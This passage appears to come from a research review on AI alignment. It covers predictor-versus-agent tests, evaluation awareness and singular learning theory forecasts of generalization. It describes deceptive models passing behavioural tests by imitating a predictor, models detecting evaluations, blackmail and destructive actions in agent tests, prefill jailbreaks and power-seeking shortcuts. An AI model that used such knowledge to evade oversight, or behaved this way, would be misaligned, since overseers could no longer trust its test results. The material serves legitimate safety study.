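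So little data could have such a large effect because the other 98% gave no evidence about whether the model was following prices or the charter. Suppose a model that follows prices makes the cheaper choice 95% of the time when the two conflict, and one that follows the charter makes it 5% of the time. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds in favour of prices by 19. Five examples multiply them by about 2.5 million, which would outweigh starting odds of a million to one for the charter. Real training doesn't follow this calculation so neatly. When the researchers reversed the experiment, a model that had learned to favour low prices still did so 46% of the time. The few moved coins in CoinRun had a similarly large effect, but a helpful one.

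Midtraining also carried over weakly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. With midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time, up from 19%, but a Gemma model with 27 billion weights improved only from 26% to 37%. In another Gemma model, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning shrank the benefit of midtraining from 34 percentage points to 8. Baines and colleagues mostly used one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods. Still, commercial training data surely contain some examples that conflict with the intended values, even if nobody adds them on purpose.

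### Broadening the training set

If models fail where training had gaps, developers could fill the gaps. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, proposes two ways to do this. Developers could add higher-stakes decisions than everyday tasks involve, such as what to do if a user argues persuasively that the model should copy its weights out of the company. They could also vary the context of each decision, including its length, its details and how much the model can reason before deciding.

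The essay compares this to teaching a network to recognize forks. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but lies between familiar examples. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is new in several ways at once. The essay likens training a chatbot and hoping it will run the world well to expecting the network to recognize the wooden fork.

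Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to their chat-based safety training, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved faster on the agent dilemmas, by a small but significant amount.

The difficulty is knowing what to vary. For forks, the number of tines and the angle of view are obvious candidates. But one commenter on the essay had spent a couple of years asking researchers how to describe the distribution of a language model's inputs and had found no good answer. The author replied that probably nobody knows. Covering every combination is impractical, because if situations differ in 20 features with three settings each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and one more feature triples the number. A network that has learned what makes something a fork doesn't need to see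 them all, but developers can't easily tell whether their network has learned this. Training for honesty might instead teach a model to be honest only when someone can check, and the two would look the same in every example that someone checked.

Unusual training examples can also look like tests. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on high-stakes dilemmas, and that the model became more aware of being evaluated. The author agreed that this seemed to have backfired. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in their test, but that it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. The training had improved the test score more than the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

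Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that customers build their own scaffolds around a model and keep changing them, so a developer who trains in one realistic scaffold still depends on the behaviour carrying over to many others.

### Using chat results to predict an agent

Chat training can improve an agent, but chat results are poor evidence of whether it has. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues found that the two charter-trained models knew the charter, endorsed it and claimed to prefer rules to profit at about the same rates, yet one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. A good result on those chat tests would therefore not help us tell which of the two models we had. Baines and colleagues compare this with a model that Anthropic trained to seek reward, which took destructive actions as an agent but looked normal in chat. The Olmo runs that often framed a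 colleague had also looked almost normal on open questions.

Kutasov and colleagues could tell that their chat data had worked because they tested the model as an agent. But this evidence is limited to the scaffolds and situations they tried, and they say they can't rule out others in which Claude would take harmful action.

A predictor that answers one question at a time is even less agentic than a chat assistant. Putting it in a scaffold would change its inputs, give its outputs effects and feed the results back to it. Chat and autonomous tasks differed in the same ways in these experiments. The experiments tested assistants, so a pure predictor's safety might carry over better, but a record of honest answers would not establish that. The theorem for Scientist AI would not establish it either, because it does not cover agents built on the predictor.

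## How to tell a predictor from an agent

Anyone who argues for trusting predictors needs a way to check that a given model is one. Measuring a model's accuracy or talking to it can't settle this, because an agent can forecast accurately and a predictor can write like an agent. Hubinger has proposed two tests based on how a model's outputs respond to new information and new situations.

### Telling the model what other AIs do

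A model that behaves helpfully could be an agent trying to help, or a predictor estimating what a helpful AI would write. Suppose a tester gives it reliable information that most helpful AIs answer in under 50 words. A predictor should switch to short answers, because the information describes what it is estimating, while an agent has less reason to change.

An agent's answers may still change somewhat, because what other helpful AIs do is evidence about what helps people. Hubinger therefore thinks the test is mainly useful for ranking models, not for classifying a single one. The test also requires the model to believe the claim about short answers. If a predictor thinks the user made it up, its answers won't change and it will look like an agent. The tester could check by asking the model to forecast another AI's answers. If that forecast doesn't change either, the model probably didn't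 believe the claim.

Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez suggested a version that can be run on current models by filling the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that wants to behave well should do so despite the examples, while a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad AI and continue behaving badly. Similarly, Marks and colleagues note that when people start an assistant's reply for it with words such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", the model often completes a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. That looks like prediction, but an agent that wants to please the user might also behave badly if it took the examples as a sign of what the user wants.

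### One author or many

A predictor spreads its probability over everyone who might have written a text, whereas an agent is a single individual. Hubinger's other test uses a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave that is meant to look like real use. Suppose 99% of deceptive AIs would recognize the test and behave well, and 1% would misbehave. A real deceptive agent is probably among the 99%, in which case it would pass every time. A predictor estimating what a deceptive AI would do should misbehave in about 1% of samples. The chance that it never does so in 500 samples is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

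An agent whose choices are partly random could also take the bait 1% of the time. A predictor can look like an individual if the earlier text has made clear who is writing, or if the software always picks the most probable token. Testers can avoid the token-picking problem by reading the model's probabilities directly.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a single hidden belief from some of a model's choices and uses it to predict the others. This explained 60–90% of the variation for highly capable models and much less for weaker ones. The strongest models also came closer to following a fixed threshold, acting whenever the belief exceeded it. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% will always take one at 60%, whereas a predictor averaging over people with different thresholds would give a probability between 0 and 1 that the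 person takes one. The stronger models therefore behaved more like one decision-maker, although a predictor of one sharply defined assistant character would too.

Hubinger thinks a predictor that imitates a deceptive AI and acts directly in the world is about as dangerous as a real deceptive AI. But the predictor should be easier to deal with, because developers can change what it predicts.

### Agent-like statements

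*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists possible markers of agency, such as how a model answers when asked whether it wants money, whether it would like to be larger, or what it would do if people tried to shut it down. A commenter objected that "I want money" is very weak evidence, because a predictor will write it whenever the character it is predicting would. A hidden agent would make inaccurate predictions that systematically steered towards some goal. A defender of the list agreed that the markers mostly don't show whether a model is a predictor, but said they show how agentic the predicted character is, which also matters for safety.

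What models write about themselves is also generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's answers about its own behaviour had a correlation of 0.24 with what it did, while other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with what it did. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well as asking it about itself. This is what we would expect if models mostly describe a typical AI, and it makes their statements about their own goals a poor test of whether they have any.

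### A forecast that changes its own outcome

The commenter's criterion is easiest to apply where a forecast can affect the event it predicts. Some of these forecasts are self-fulfilling, but others cause their own errors. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of such cases, gives the example of a navigation app that predicts which route will be fastest, after which the route becomes congested because drivers follow the advice.

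Suppose a newspaper will publish an AI's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the published figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. A forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate if published.

A predictor that starts from its private estimate of 10%, and checks whether publication would make it wrong, answers 10%. A system that chooses its answer to minimize its expected loss does something else. Using the logarithmic loss described earlier, the expected loss is:

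- for 10%: −0.1 × ln 0.1 − 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.33
- for 99%: −0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06

It publishes 99% and causes a bank failure, because a near-certain disaster is easier to forecast than an uncertain month.

| System | Private forecast | Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| System minimizing its loss | 10% | 99% | 99% |
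| System that wants the bank to fail | 10% | 50% or more, such as 99% | 99% |
| System that wants the bank to survive | 10% | Below 50%, such as 10% | 10% |

The system that wants the bank to fail could have a perfect accuracy record as long as it chose 99%, so checking its accuracy would not expose it. The system that wants the bank to survive can give the same answers as the predictor.

Comparing a model's private and published forecasts helps to tell whether it is a predictor or an agent. Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling a model that its users will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A bias towards simple experiments, whose results are easier to predict, would suggest that the model is choosing its forecasts for their effects. For comparison, the researchers would then ask again, this time telling the model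 that the users will ignore its answer.

A difference between the two answers does not prove agency, because an honest predictor should also change its forecast if publishing it would make it wrong, as with the congested route. To tell the two apart, testers would need many questions with more than one accurate answer. A system minimizing its loss would favour whichever outcome was more certain, while a system with a goal would favour whichever outcome served that goal.

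Training on historical text doesn't reward either habit, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes ways they could still arise. A model might learn to search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best in use. The consequence-invariance requirement for Scientist AI is meant to rule out the second. The paper also points out that a forecast affects the outcome only through people's reactions, so asking for a separate forecast for each reaction removes the effect. The AI would then give 10% if depositors stay calm and 99% if they panic. But if a regulator uses such forecasts to choose between policies, the AI could influence the choice by misreporting some of them.

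### The conditioning hypothesis

According to the conditioning hypothesis introduced earlier, an assistant is still a predictor, and training has only changed which author it expects:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, author) × P(author | prompt)

The sum covers every kind of author who might be writing. For each one, the first factor is what that author would write, and the second is how likely that author is. On this hypothesis, assistant training changes only the second factor, making helpful authors more probable, much as a prompt could. Marks and colleagues call a strict version of this view "fine-tuning = conditioning".

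The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if assistants could do things that no prompt could get from their base models, or if training created new internal machinery for pursuing goals. The same is true if the assistant's preferences affected predictions about things no author controls, such as a fair coin flip.

Early evidence came from *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF versions were worse at predicting text from all nine collections tested, including chat data like their own training data. Training them further on each collection did not close the gap.

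The assistants predicted their own text better than the base models did, giving their top choice of token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7. If those figures held at every step, the most probable ten-token continuation would have a probability of about 35% for the assistant and less than 3% for the base model. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared, on average, in 60% of an assistant's answers to a prompt. They suggest that such repeated phrases act as a blueprint for a long answer. They propose a basic trade-off in which an agent has to make its own future predictable, while a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty about what other people will write.

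Much of this is compatible with conditioning. A predictor that expects a helpful assistant should predict news stories badly and an assistant's answers well. The failure to recover after more training is harder to explain, but training could have damaged the predictor rather than created an agent. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that newer assistants also implicitly recognize their own text and become much more confident when continuing it. The paper interprets this as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one.

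### Fair coins and preferred tasks

The coin-flip experiment described earlier is a more direct test of conditioning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to a harmless task, and its base model did not. Conditioning makes helpful authors more probable, which shouldn't change the odds of a fair coin.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, using 100 pairs of harmless and harmful tasks. Each pair appeared in four versions to cancel out any preference for "heads" or for the task described first. The bias is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores zero. Base models stayed near zero, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen model. Among six assistants studied more closely, the bias ranged from +0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B to +0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B, or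 an 83% chance of the harmless outcome. The bias generally grew with model size.

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released copies from each stage of its training, so Nguyen could see where the bias came from. It was about +0.10 in the base model, barely changed with supervised fine-tuning, and rose to about +0.40 when the developers trained the model to prefer better chat responses over worse ones. A related OLMo model went through the same stages but never acquired the bias. Its preference training compared strong and weak reasoning instead of chat responses. The bias apparently depended more on what the developers rewarded than on the type of training.

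Training on bad advice, which causes emergent misalignment, also changed the bias. Risky financial advice cut it from +0.62 to +0.11 in Qwen 2.5 14B and reversed it to −0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B. The users in that training data made ordinary requests, so the data gave no new evidence about what users are like. The bias seems to follow the assistant's own preferences. Within each of the six models, it also tended to be larger for pairs where the assistant more strongly preferred the harmless task.

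These results count against the strict hypothesis, at least for the models that show the bias. Its defenders could reply that the model has learned to expect stories in which things go as the assistant would like, which would still be a prediction, though badly calibrated. Nguyen can't tell whether the assistant's character is affecting how the model represents the user or whether the predictor itself has acquired a preference. Some of the preference may already be present in the base model. When Nguyen estimated the bias layer by layer in the OLMo base model, it rose to +0.31, then fell to +0.10 in the final layers.

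Marks and colleagues cite other evidence against the strict view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without chat formatting. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. A looser version of the hypothesis, in which post-training leaves most of the predictor intact but adds some preferences, fits the evidence better. But arguments that rely on a predictor having no preferences don't apply to such a model.

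### Goals and plans inside the network

Researchers have also looked for goals in models' behavior. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal, so that a lack of skill isn't mistaken for a lack of motivation.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it had learned to value keys, like the agent that hoarded them in the chest game, or was predicting what players usually do with keys.

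The researchers therefore trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. With these they recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. These results help explain how the model navigates, but they don't show whether it would pursue the goal without an instruction.

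Finding a plan inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied models completing rhyming couplets. In all three model families they tested, a probe at the end of the first line could read information about the coming rhyme. But altering the internal activity at that point changed the rhymes only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.

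In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a broader conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. By changing a model's internal activity at the end of one line, they could change the rhyme at the end of the next and the words leading up to it. They found such planning in base models as well as assistants. Some of the disagreement may be about location, because they could intervene on the rhyming word as well as on the line break.

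In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition of planning. They counted an internal feature as part of a plan only if it represented a later token and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed the tokens in between and removed the later token. They tested the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B on 60 programming problems it could solve, and could classify its method on 24. It planned on 13 of these and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 problems where the assistant improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where it planned.

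The base model often planned on the other problems too, but badly. On one problem, it prepared for both the right formula and a wrong one, and it produced the right one when the researchers suppressed the wrong plan. Nainani and colleagues conclude that assistant training refines planning instead of creating it, though their evidence comes from a few problems and one small model.

Predicting people who plan requires some planning, so planning in a base model is not a sign that it has goals of its own. This planning is about which words will come next. Researchers would have to find plans in which the model chooses words for their effects on the world to show that it is an agent in the sense that matters for safety.

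### Models that recognize the test

All these tests assume that the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal signs of such awareness in six open models. Given one test prompt and one real user's prompt, their probe at the best layer could tell which was which more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in style and subject between test questions and real conversations may explain some of this result.

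Olmo3 base models already represented the difference between being tested and not being tested, and supervised fine-tuning made it clearer. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge found at least a weak sign of this awareness in 0.9% of outputs from the 32-billion-parameter base model and 6.1% from its reasoning version. The internal signal also correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with which prompts produced such remarks. So a model's failure to mention a test is little evidence that it hasn't detected one.

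An agent that recognized these tests could pass them by imitating a predictor. It could call the coin fair, continue the bad examples and give the same forecast in public as in private. Hubinger and colleagues accept that behavioural tests can't rule out deception, and recommend using them to look for early signs of it. They also warn against training on the test questions, because a model can learn the right answers without changing how it behaves in other situations. A biased coin is therefore a more informative test than a fair one, since the model is less likely to have learned the answer in training.

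A change in behaviour under test is also ambiguous. A predictor that detected the test might predict how an AI behaves when people are watching, and so act differently without any goal of its own.

Internal measurements could help if they showed that a model hadn't recognized a particular test, but a probe that misranks three in ten pairs is too unreliable for that. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the internal signal, models more often mentioned that they were being tested. Weakening it didn't consistently make such remarks rarer, though there were few to begin with. Researchers therefore don't yet have a reliable way to make a model treat a test as real use, or to confirm that it has done so.

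## Theories that could predict generalization in advance

A model may recognize a test, but it can't influence a forecast that researchers make before they train it. They would use the training data, the type of network and the training method to predict which of the many models that fit the data equally well will result from training, and how that model will behave on other kinds of input.

Companies can already use scaling laws to forecast a model's average loss from its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Predicting how well the model will do at a particular task is much harder, as Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Two models with the same loss can also behave differently in use, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict how a model will behave.

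### The free energy of a region

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, studies an idealized learner. This learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of a network's weights and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it sees data. For a region of weight settings around one solution, the theory defines a free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight after the update. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. With n examples,

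free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

Here the loss is the average loss of the best model in the region, the logarithm is natural, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's effective complexity.

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss exceeds the minimum by (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with a loss within ε of the minimum form a strip. The strip's area is proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss instead exceeds the minimum by u² + v², the data determine both weights. The settings then form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, and directions that don't affect the loss add nothing. Twice λ is therefore roughly the number of parameters the solution uses, which can be far smaller than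 the number the network has.

The λ log n term follows from this. After n examples, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum are improbable. The remaining volume is about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total weight is about e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that weight is about n × loss + λ log n.

The same coefficient, λ, helps explain why large networks do well on held-out data. In classical theory, a model with d parameters trained on n examples has an expected extra loss of about d/(2n) on new data. With a billion parameters and a million examples, that is 500, which is far too pessimistic. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ replaces d/2 in networks, so the expected extra loss is about λ/n. However, this result only covers new data from the training distribution. For other inputs, the theory can at best identify the region where the learner will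 end up, and researchers still have to find out how models in that region behave.

The counting arguments about deceptive models relied on invented program lengths, but researchers can estimate λ for a real network by randomly perturbing its weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

### When a less accurate model wins

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 10, while region B has a loss of 0 and a λ of 50. A loss of 0.01 is small, since it means giving the right answer a probability of about 99%.

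| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 | A |
| 42,600 | 533 | 533 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 | B |

The two regions are equally probable when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 40/0.01 = 4,000. This gives an n of about 42,600. The shift from A to B is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. A thousand examples before the crossover, A is more than 8,000 times as probable as B, and a thousand examples after it, B is more probable by about the same factor.

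Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this result to argue that training may lead to a simple, dangerous solution instead of the intended one. Let B be the behaviour developers intend, with all its exceptions and fine moral distinctions, and let A be a shortcut that gets most training examples right. Training can settle on A even if the data make B the unique best solution. They worry that real data are full of simple patterns that would make harmful shortcuts. One is that some means, such as gaining power, are useful for almost any goal. Another is that humans are comparatively poor at making decisions, which might lead a very capable AI to sideline people without openly defying them.

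A dangerous shortcut might go wrong only in rare cases, which would make the difference in average loss very small. If the difference in the example were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the shortcut would remain more probable until about 6.3 million examples. If there were no difference, as with a deceptive model that behaves perfectly in training, more data would never help, because the odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ would grow roughly as n raised to the power of the difference in λ.

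This shows that a learner can end up with a worse solution because it is simpler, but not that any real training run will. Nobody has estimated λ for a set of human values or for a dangerous shortcut, and the intended behaviour could turn out to be the simpler of the two. The theory is also exact only for Bayesian learning, not for the step-by-step training that developers use, though there is some evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers that first approached a general method for a regression problem, with a low λ, and later moved to memorizing the training problems, with a higher one. In that case the simpler solution also generalized better.

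### Agents that pass through simpler goals

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. They tested it on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In one version, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the training levels and in a random place in the rest.

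The agent typically went through three stages. At first it moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally it took a shortest path to the cheese. The average estimates of λ over 25 runs were 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages. The agent therefore became more complex as its regret fell, which is what the theory predicts.

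If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal, much like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right. Under the formula, this could happen because heading for the corner is simpler than finding the cheese, and the simpler policy can be favored until there is enough data to justify the extra complexity. But Elliott and colleagues predicted only that λ would rise as regret fell, not when each stage would start. Their proof also assumes that the best policy gets the best possible result every time, which excludes most environments that involve chance.

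In a second study, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) looked for the training levels that matter most to the network's development. A susceptibility measures how much the effective complexity of one part of a network would change if a certain kind of input became slightly more common. To estimate it without retraining the network, researchers perturb that part's weights and measure how the overall regret and the regret on those inputs vary together.

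During the first stage, the agent's moves did not depend on where the cheese was. Even so, the susceptibilities singled out a few unusual levels, such as those with the mouse on the top row and the cheese just below the top-left corner. The researchers suspected that these levels helped the agent reach the final stage later. When they removed these levels from training, the share of runs that reached the final stage fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. Removing a matching set of levels from the opposite corner had no significant effect (89.0%). This is a real success because nothing in the agent's behaviour during the first stage suggested that those levels were important.

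Other results were harder to explain. Agents that had gone through the corner-seeking stage should have treated the four directions more unequally afterwards if they kept traces of it. But when the researchers tried to divert agents by altering their internal activity, they found more inequality in those that had skipped the stage. They also informally tried using susceptibilities to design better training levels, without clear results.

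### Choosing which rule a network learns

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came closest to the kind of forecast that safety arguments need. They trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. Two rules fitted all the training data. One checks the nesting, and the other only counts opening and closing brackets to see if the numbers match. The rules give different answers on sequences such as "())(", which the researchers left out of training and used as a test. With the original data, most networks learned to count but some learned to check nesting, and average test accuracy was 31%.

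The theory predicts that, of two solutions with equal loss, the learner will favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore took networks that had learned each rule and measured which training examples would raise its λ. Correctly nested sequences with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))", raised λ for the nesting rule but hardly changed it for the counting rule. They predicted that adding such sequences would make networks learn to count. All 100 networks they then trained learned to count, and average test accuracy fell to 0.4%.

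Both rules reject the added sequences, so they gave no direct evidence about which rule was right. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in a few levels helped because the two goals required different behavior in those levels. Developers who look only for examples that contradict a bad rule may therefore miss part of what determines the rule a model learns.

The reverse experiment was less successful. Wang and Murfet added sequences that should have made the counting rule more complex, but both rules became simpler, the nesting rule more so. Average accuracy rose to 49.7%, as they wanted, but for a different reason than they intended. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes small changes.

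To use this method against deception, researchers would need to know both solutions in advance and have a trained example of each. They could deliberately train a model to be deceptive, but its λ might differ from that of a model that became deceptive on its own.

### Does the theory apply to large networks?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the free energy formula is correct given enough data, but doubts that real networks are ever trained on enough. The formula's proof keeps the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples grows without limit. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, so a network with billions of parameters would need far more examples than anyone could collect.

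He also objects that the theory's distinctive predictions require some directions in weight space to have exactly no effect on the loss. Suppose the loss rises by u² + 0.000001v², with v between −1 and 1. In the limit of infinite data, the data determine both weights and λ is 1. But with far fewer than a million examples, the data hardly constrain v, so the learner behaves as if λ were 1/2. A large network may have many directions like v, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that don't.

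Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the prediction fails. The first is a network learning modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. The second is writing a large table of weights as the product of two smaller ones. For tables like those in real networks, the theory is wrong even about how fast free energy grows with the amount of data.

He still values much of the experimental work, because estimates of λ and susceptibilities can reveal something about a network even if the formula doesn't hold. The bracket experiment, for example, succeeded regardless of what explains its success. But a calculation like the one that gave 42,600 examples depends on the formula, so his objection matters most for predicting when a model will switch from one solution to another.

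Evidence from large models is limited. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They disabled or altered parts of the model to find out which ones it used to match brackets. They then measured how steeply the loss rose when they changed the weights of each of the model's 144 components, at 154 points in training. Changes in steepness had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the component mattered, but much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model.

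Ji and colleagues also found that, at this scale, the standard method of estimating λ typically changes each weight by several times the weight's own size, which alters the model's predictions. The estimate may then describe networks quite unlike the trained one. Other researchers have applied such methods to models with up to 9 billion weights, but measuring a trained model is much easier than predicting what training will produce.

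### An ideal predictor that nobody can run

Universal induction starts from the best possible learner instead of neural networks. Because of the "no free lunch" theorem, even this learner needs a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards programs that are short given all the information we already have.

The basic version, Solomonoff induction, combines the predictions of every possible computer program. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of about 2^−ℓ and loses influence when it predicts badly. The combination therefore gives any sequence of data at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that the program gives it. Taking negative logarithms to base 2 gives:

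total loss of the combination ≤ total loss of the program + ℓ

If some 1,000-bit program predicts a million bits of data well, the combination does at most 0.001 bits worse per prediction than that program on average. This holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

This guarantee is limited because a program's length depends on the programming language. A good translation program might take billions of bits to write from scratch but only a short command to download. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the programs look things up in a store of existing information, such as a snapshot of the web. They prove that another predictor's advantage over this version is at most the amount of extra information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. For example, a program containing next year's football results would predict them better, but nobody can write that program today.

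The guarantee is only relative, so the ideal predictor may still be inaccurate if no accessible program could find a pattern in the data. The guarantee also limits the total loss but not when the errors occur. An allowance of 1,000 bits permits about 100 predictions that give the true outcome only a one-in-1,000 chance. The predictor would usually learn quickly from such mistakes, but this doesn't help if the first one is catastrophic. A predictor that has seen only harmless situations could meet the bound and still be badly wrong about the first dangerous one.

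Nobody can compute the ideal predictor. Combining all programs requires determining what each one will output, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever output anything more. A predictor that a computer can run lacks the ideal predictor's guarantee. For any such predictor, there is a sequence in which the next bit is always the one it gives the lower probability. Its loss is at least one bit at every step, while a program that gives the opposite bit a probability near 1 loses almost nothing. Adding that program makes the combination slower, and another sequence can be constructed against the new combination in the same way.

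Ebtekar and colleagues think that modern AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, but describe the evidence as preliminary. One piece of evidence is that, as described earlier, more of a network's possible weight settings produce functions that need only a few neurons. Other researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs and found that the networks could predict new sequences. These results suggest a bias towards short programs, which would help to explain why networks generalize at all, but we can't tell from them which of two short programs a given model has learned.

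### Measuring generalization propensities

Daniel Tan, who also worked on inoculation prompting, proposes a more empirical approach in *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*. Tan defines a model's generalization propensities as its tendencies to learn some policies over others that achieve a similar loss. He hopes developers could give models a propensity to learn good policies, because reward hacking and scheming are hard to train against by looking at behaviour alone.

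Each measurement pairs a narrow set of training examples with a test for some broader trait. The experiments on emergent misalignment are Tan's main example. With many pairs, researchers could build something like a personality profile of a model. They would then repeat the measurements after changing the training process, for instance by filtering the pretraining data or adding inoculation prompts. Tan also wants to know how these changes combine, because a change that works on its own could make a model harder to align later.

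A reader objected that existing research on inductive bias concerns much simpler properties than scheming. Tan agreed, and prefers the term "propensity" partly for that reason. The approach doesn't need a theory that connects weights to motives, but it has no formula for extrapolating beyond the cases researchers have measured.

Tan's agenda includes no results, but several of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier have this form. Tan and colleagues correctly predicted when inoculation prompts would start to work, and Mukherjee and colleagues forecast fairly well how far flattery and unsafe advice would spread in a new model. But Jose and Stastny's attempt to make learned reward hacking less harmful backfired.

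The method is least reliable for the traits that worry Tan most. A test for flattery works because the model has no reason to hide its flattery, but a scheming model would try to pass a test for scheming. Researchers would have to measure propensities in models too weak to scheme and hope that the results carried over to stronger ones, which is another assumption about generalization.

### What each approach has forecast

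| Approach | What it can forecast | Best forecast so far | Forecasts in large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Which solution a learner will favour | All 100 small networks learned the predicted bracket rule | None of this kind; measurements only |
| Universal induction | A limit on how much better another predictor can do | A proof about an ideal learner | None about a particular model |
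| Generalization propensities | How far a trained behaviour will spread | Spread of flattery and unsafe advice in a new model | Several, for traits that researchers had already measured in other models |

The propensity experiments have the best record in language models of practical size, and developers could use them now to check new models for familiar problems. Singular learning theory has done better at the harder task of predicting which of two equally accurate solutions a network will learn, but only in networks small enough for researchers to know both solutions. If its methods worked in large models, they could also help estimate how common dangerous predictors are in a loss band, an estimate that the safety theorem for Scientist AI requires. Universal induction is more useful as a standard for judging learners than as a way to predict what a particular learner will do.

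None of the three has produced a result that distinguishes predictors from agents. In singular learning theory, both face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, with accuracy measured by loss for predictors and by regret for agents. Any difference in safety would have to come from the solutions available to each, and nobody has compared the λ of a predictor with that of an agent that predicts equally well. Universal induction doesn't distinguish them either. Until their predictions differ, it weights a program that simply predicts text and one that simulates a schemer predicting text by length alone.

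Elliott and colleagues do suggest one reason to worry more about agents. An agent that trains in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, or it could learn to gain resources and control, which helps in most of them. The second policy might be simpler, so training could favour it even if it earned somewhat less reward. Acquiring resources should not lower the training loss of a model that only predicts text. This is a plausible reason to expect predictors to be safer, but Elliott and colleagues did not test it in their experiments, where the mouse could acquire only cheese.

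## Safety measures that need weaker assumptions

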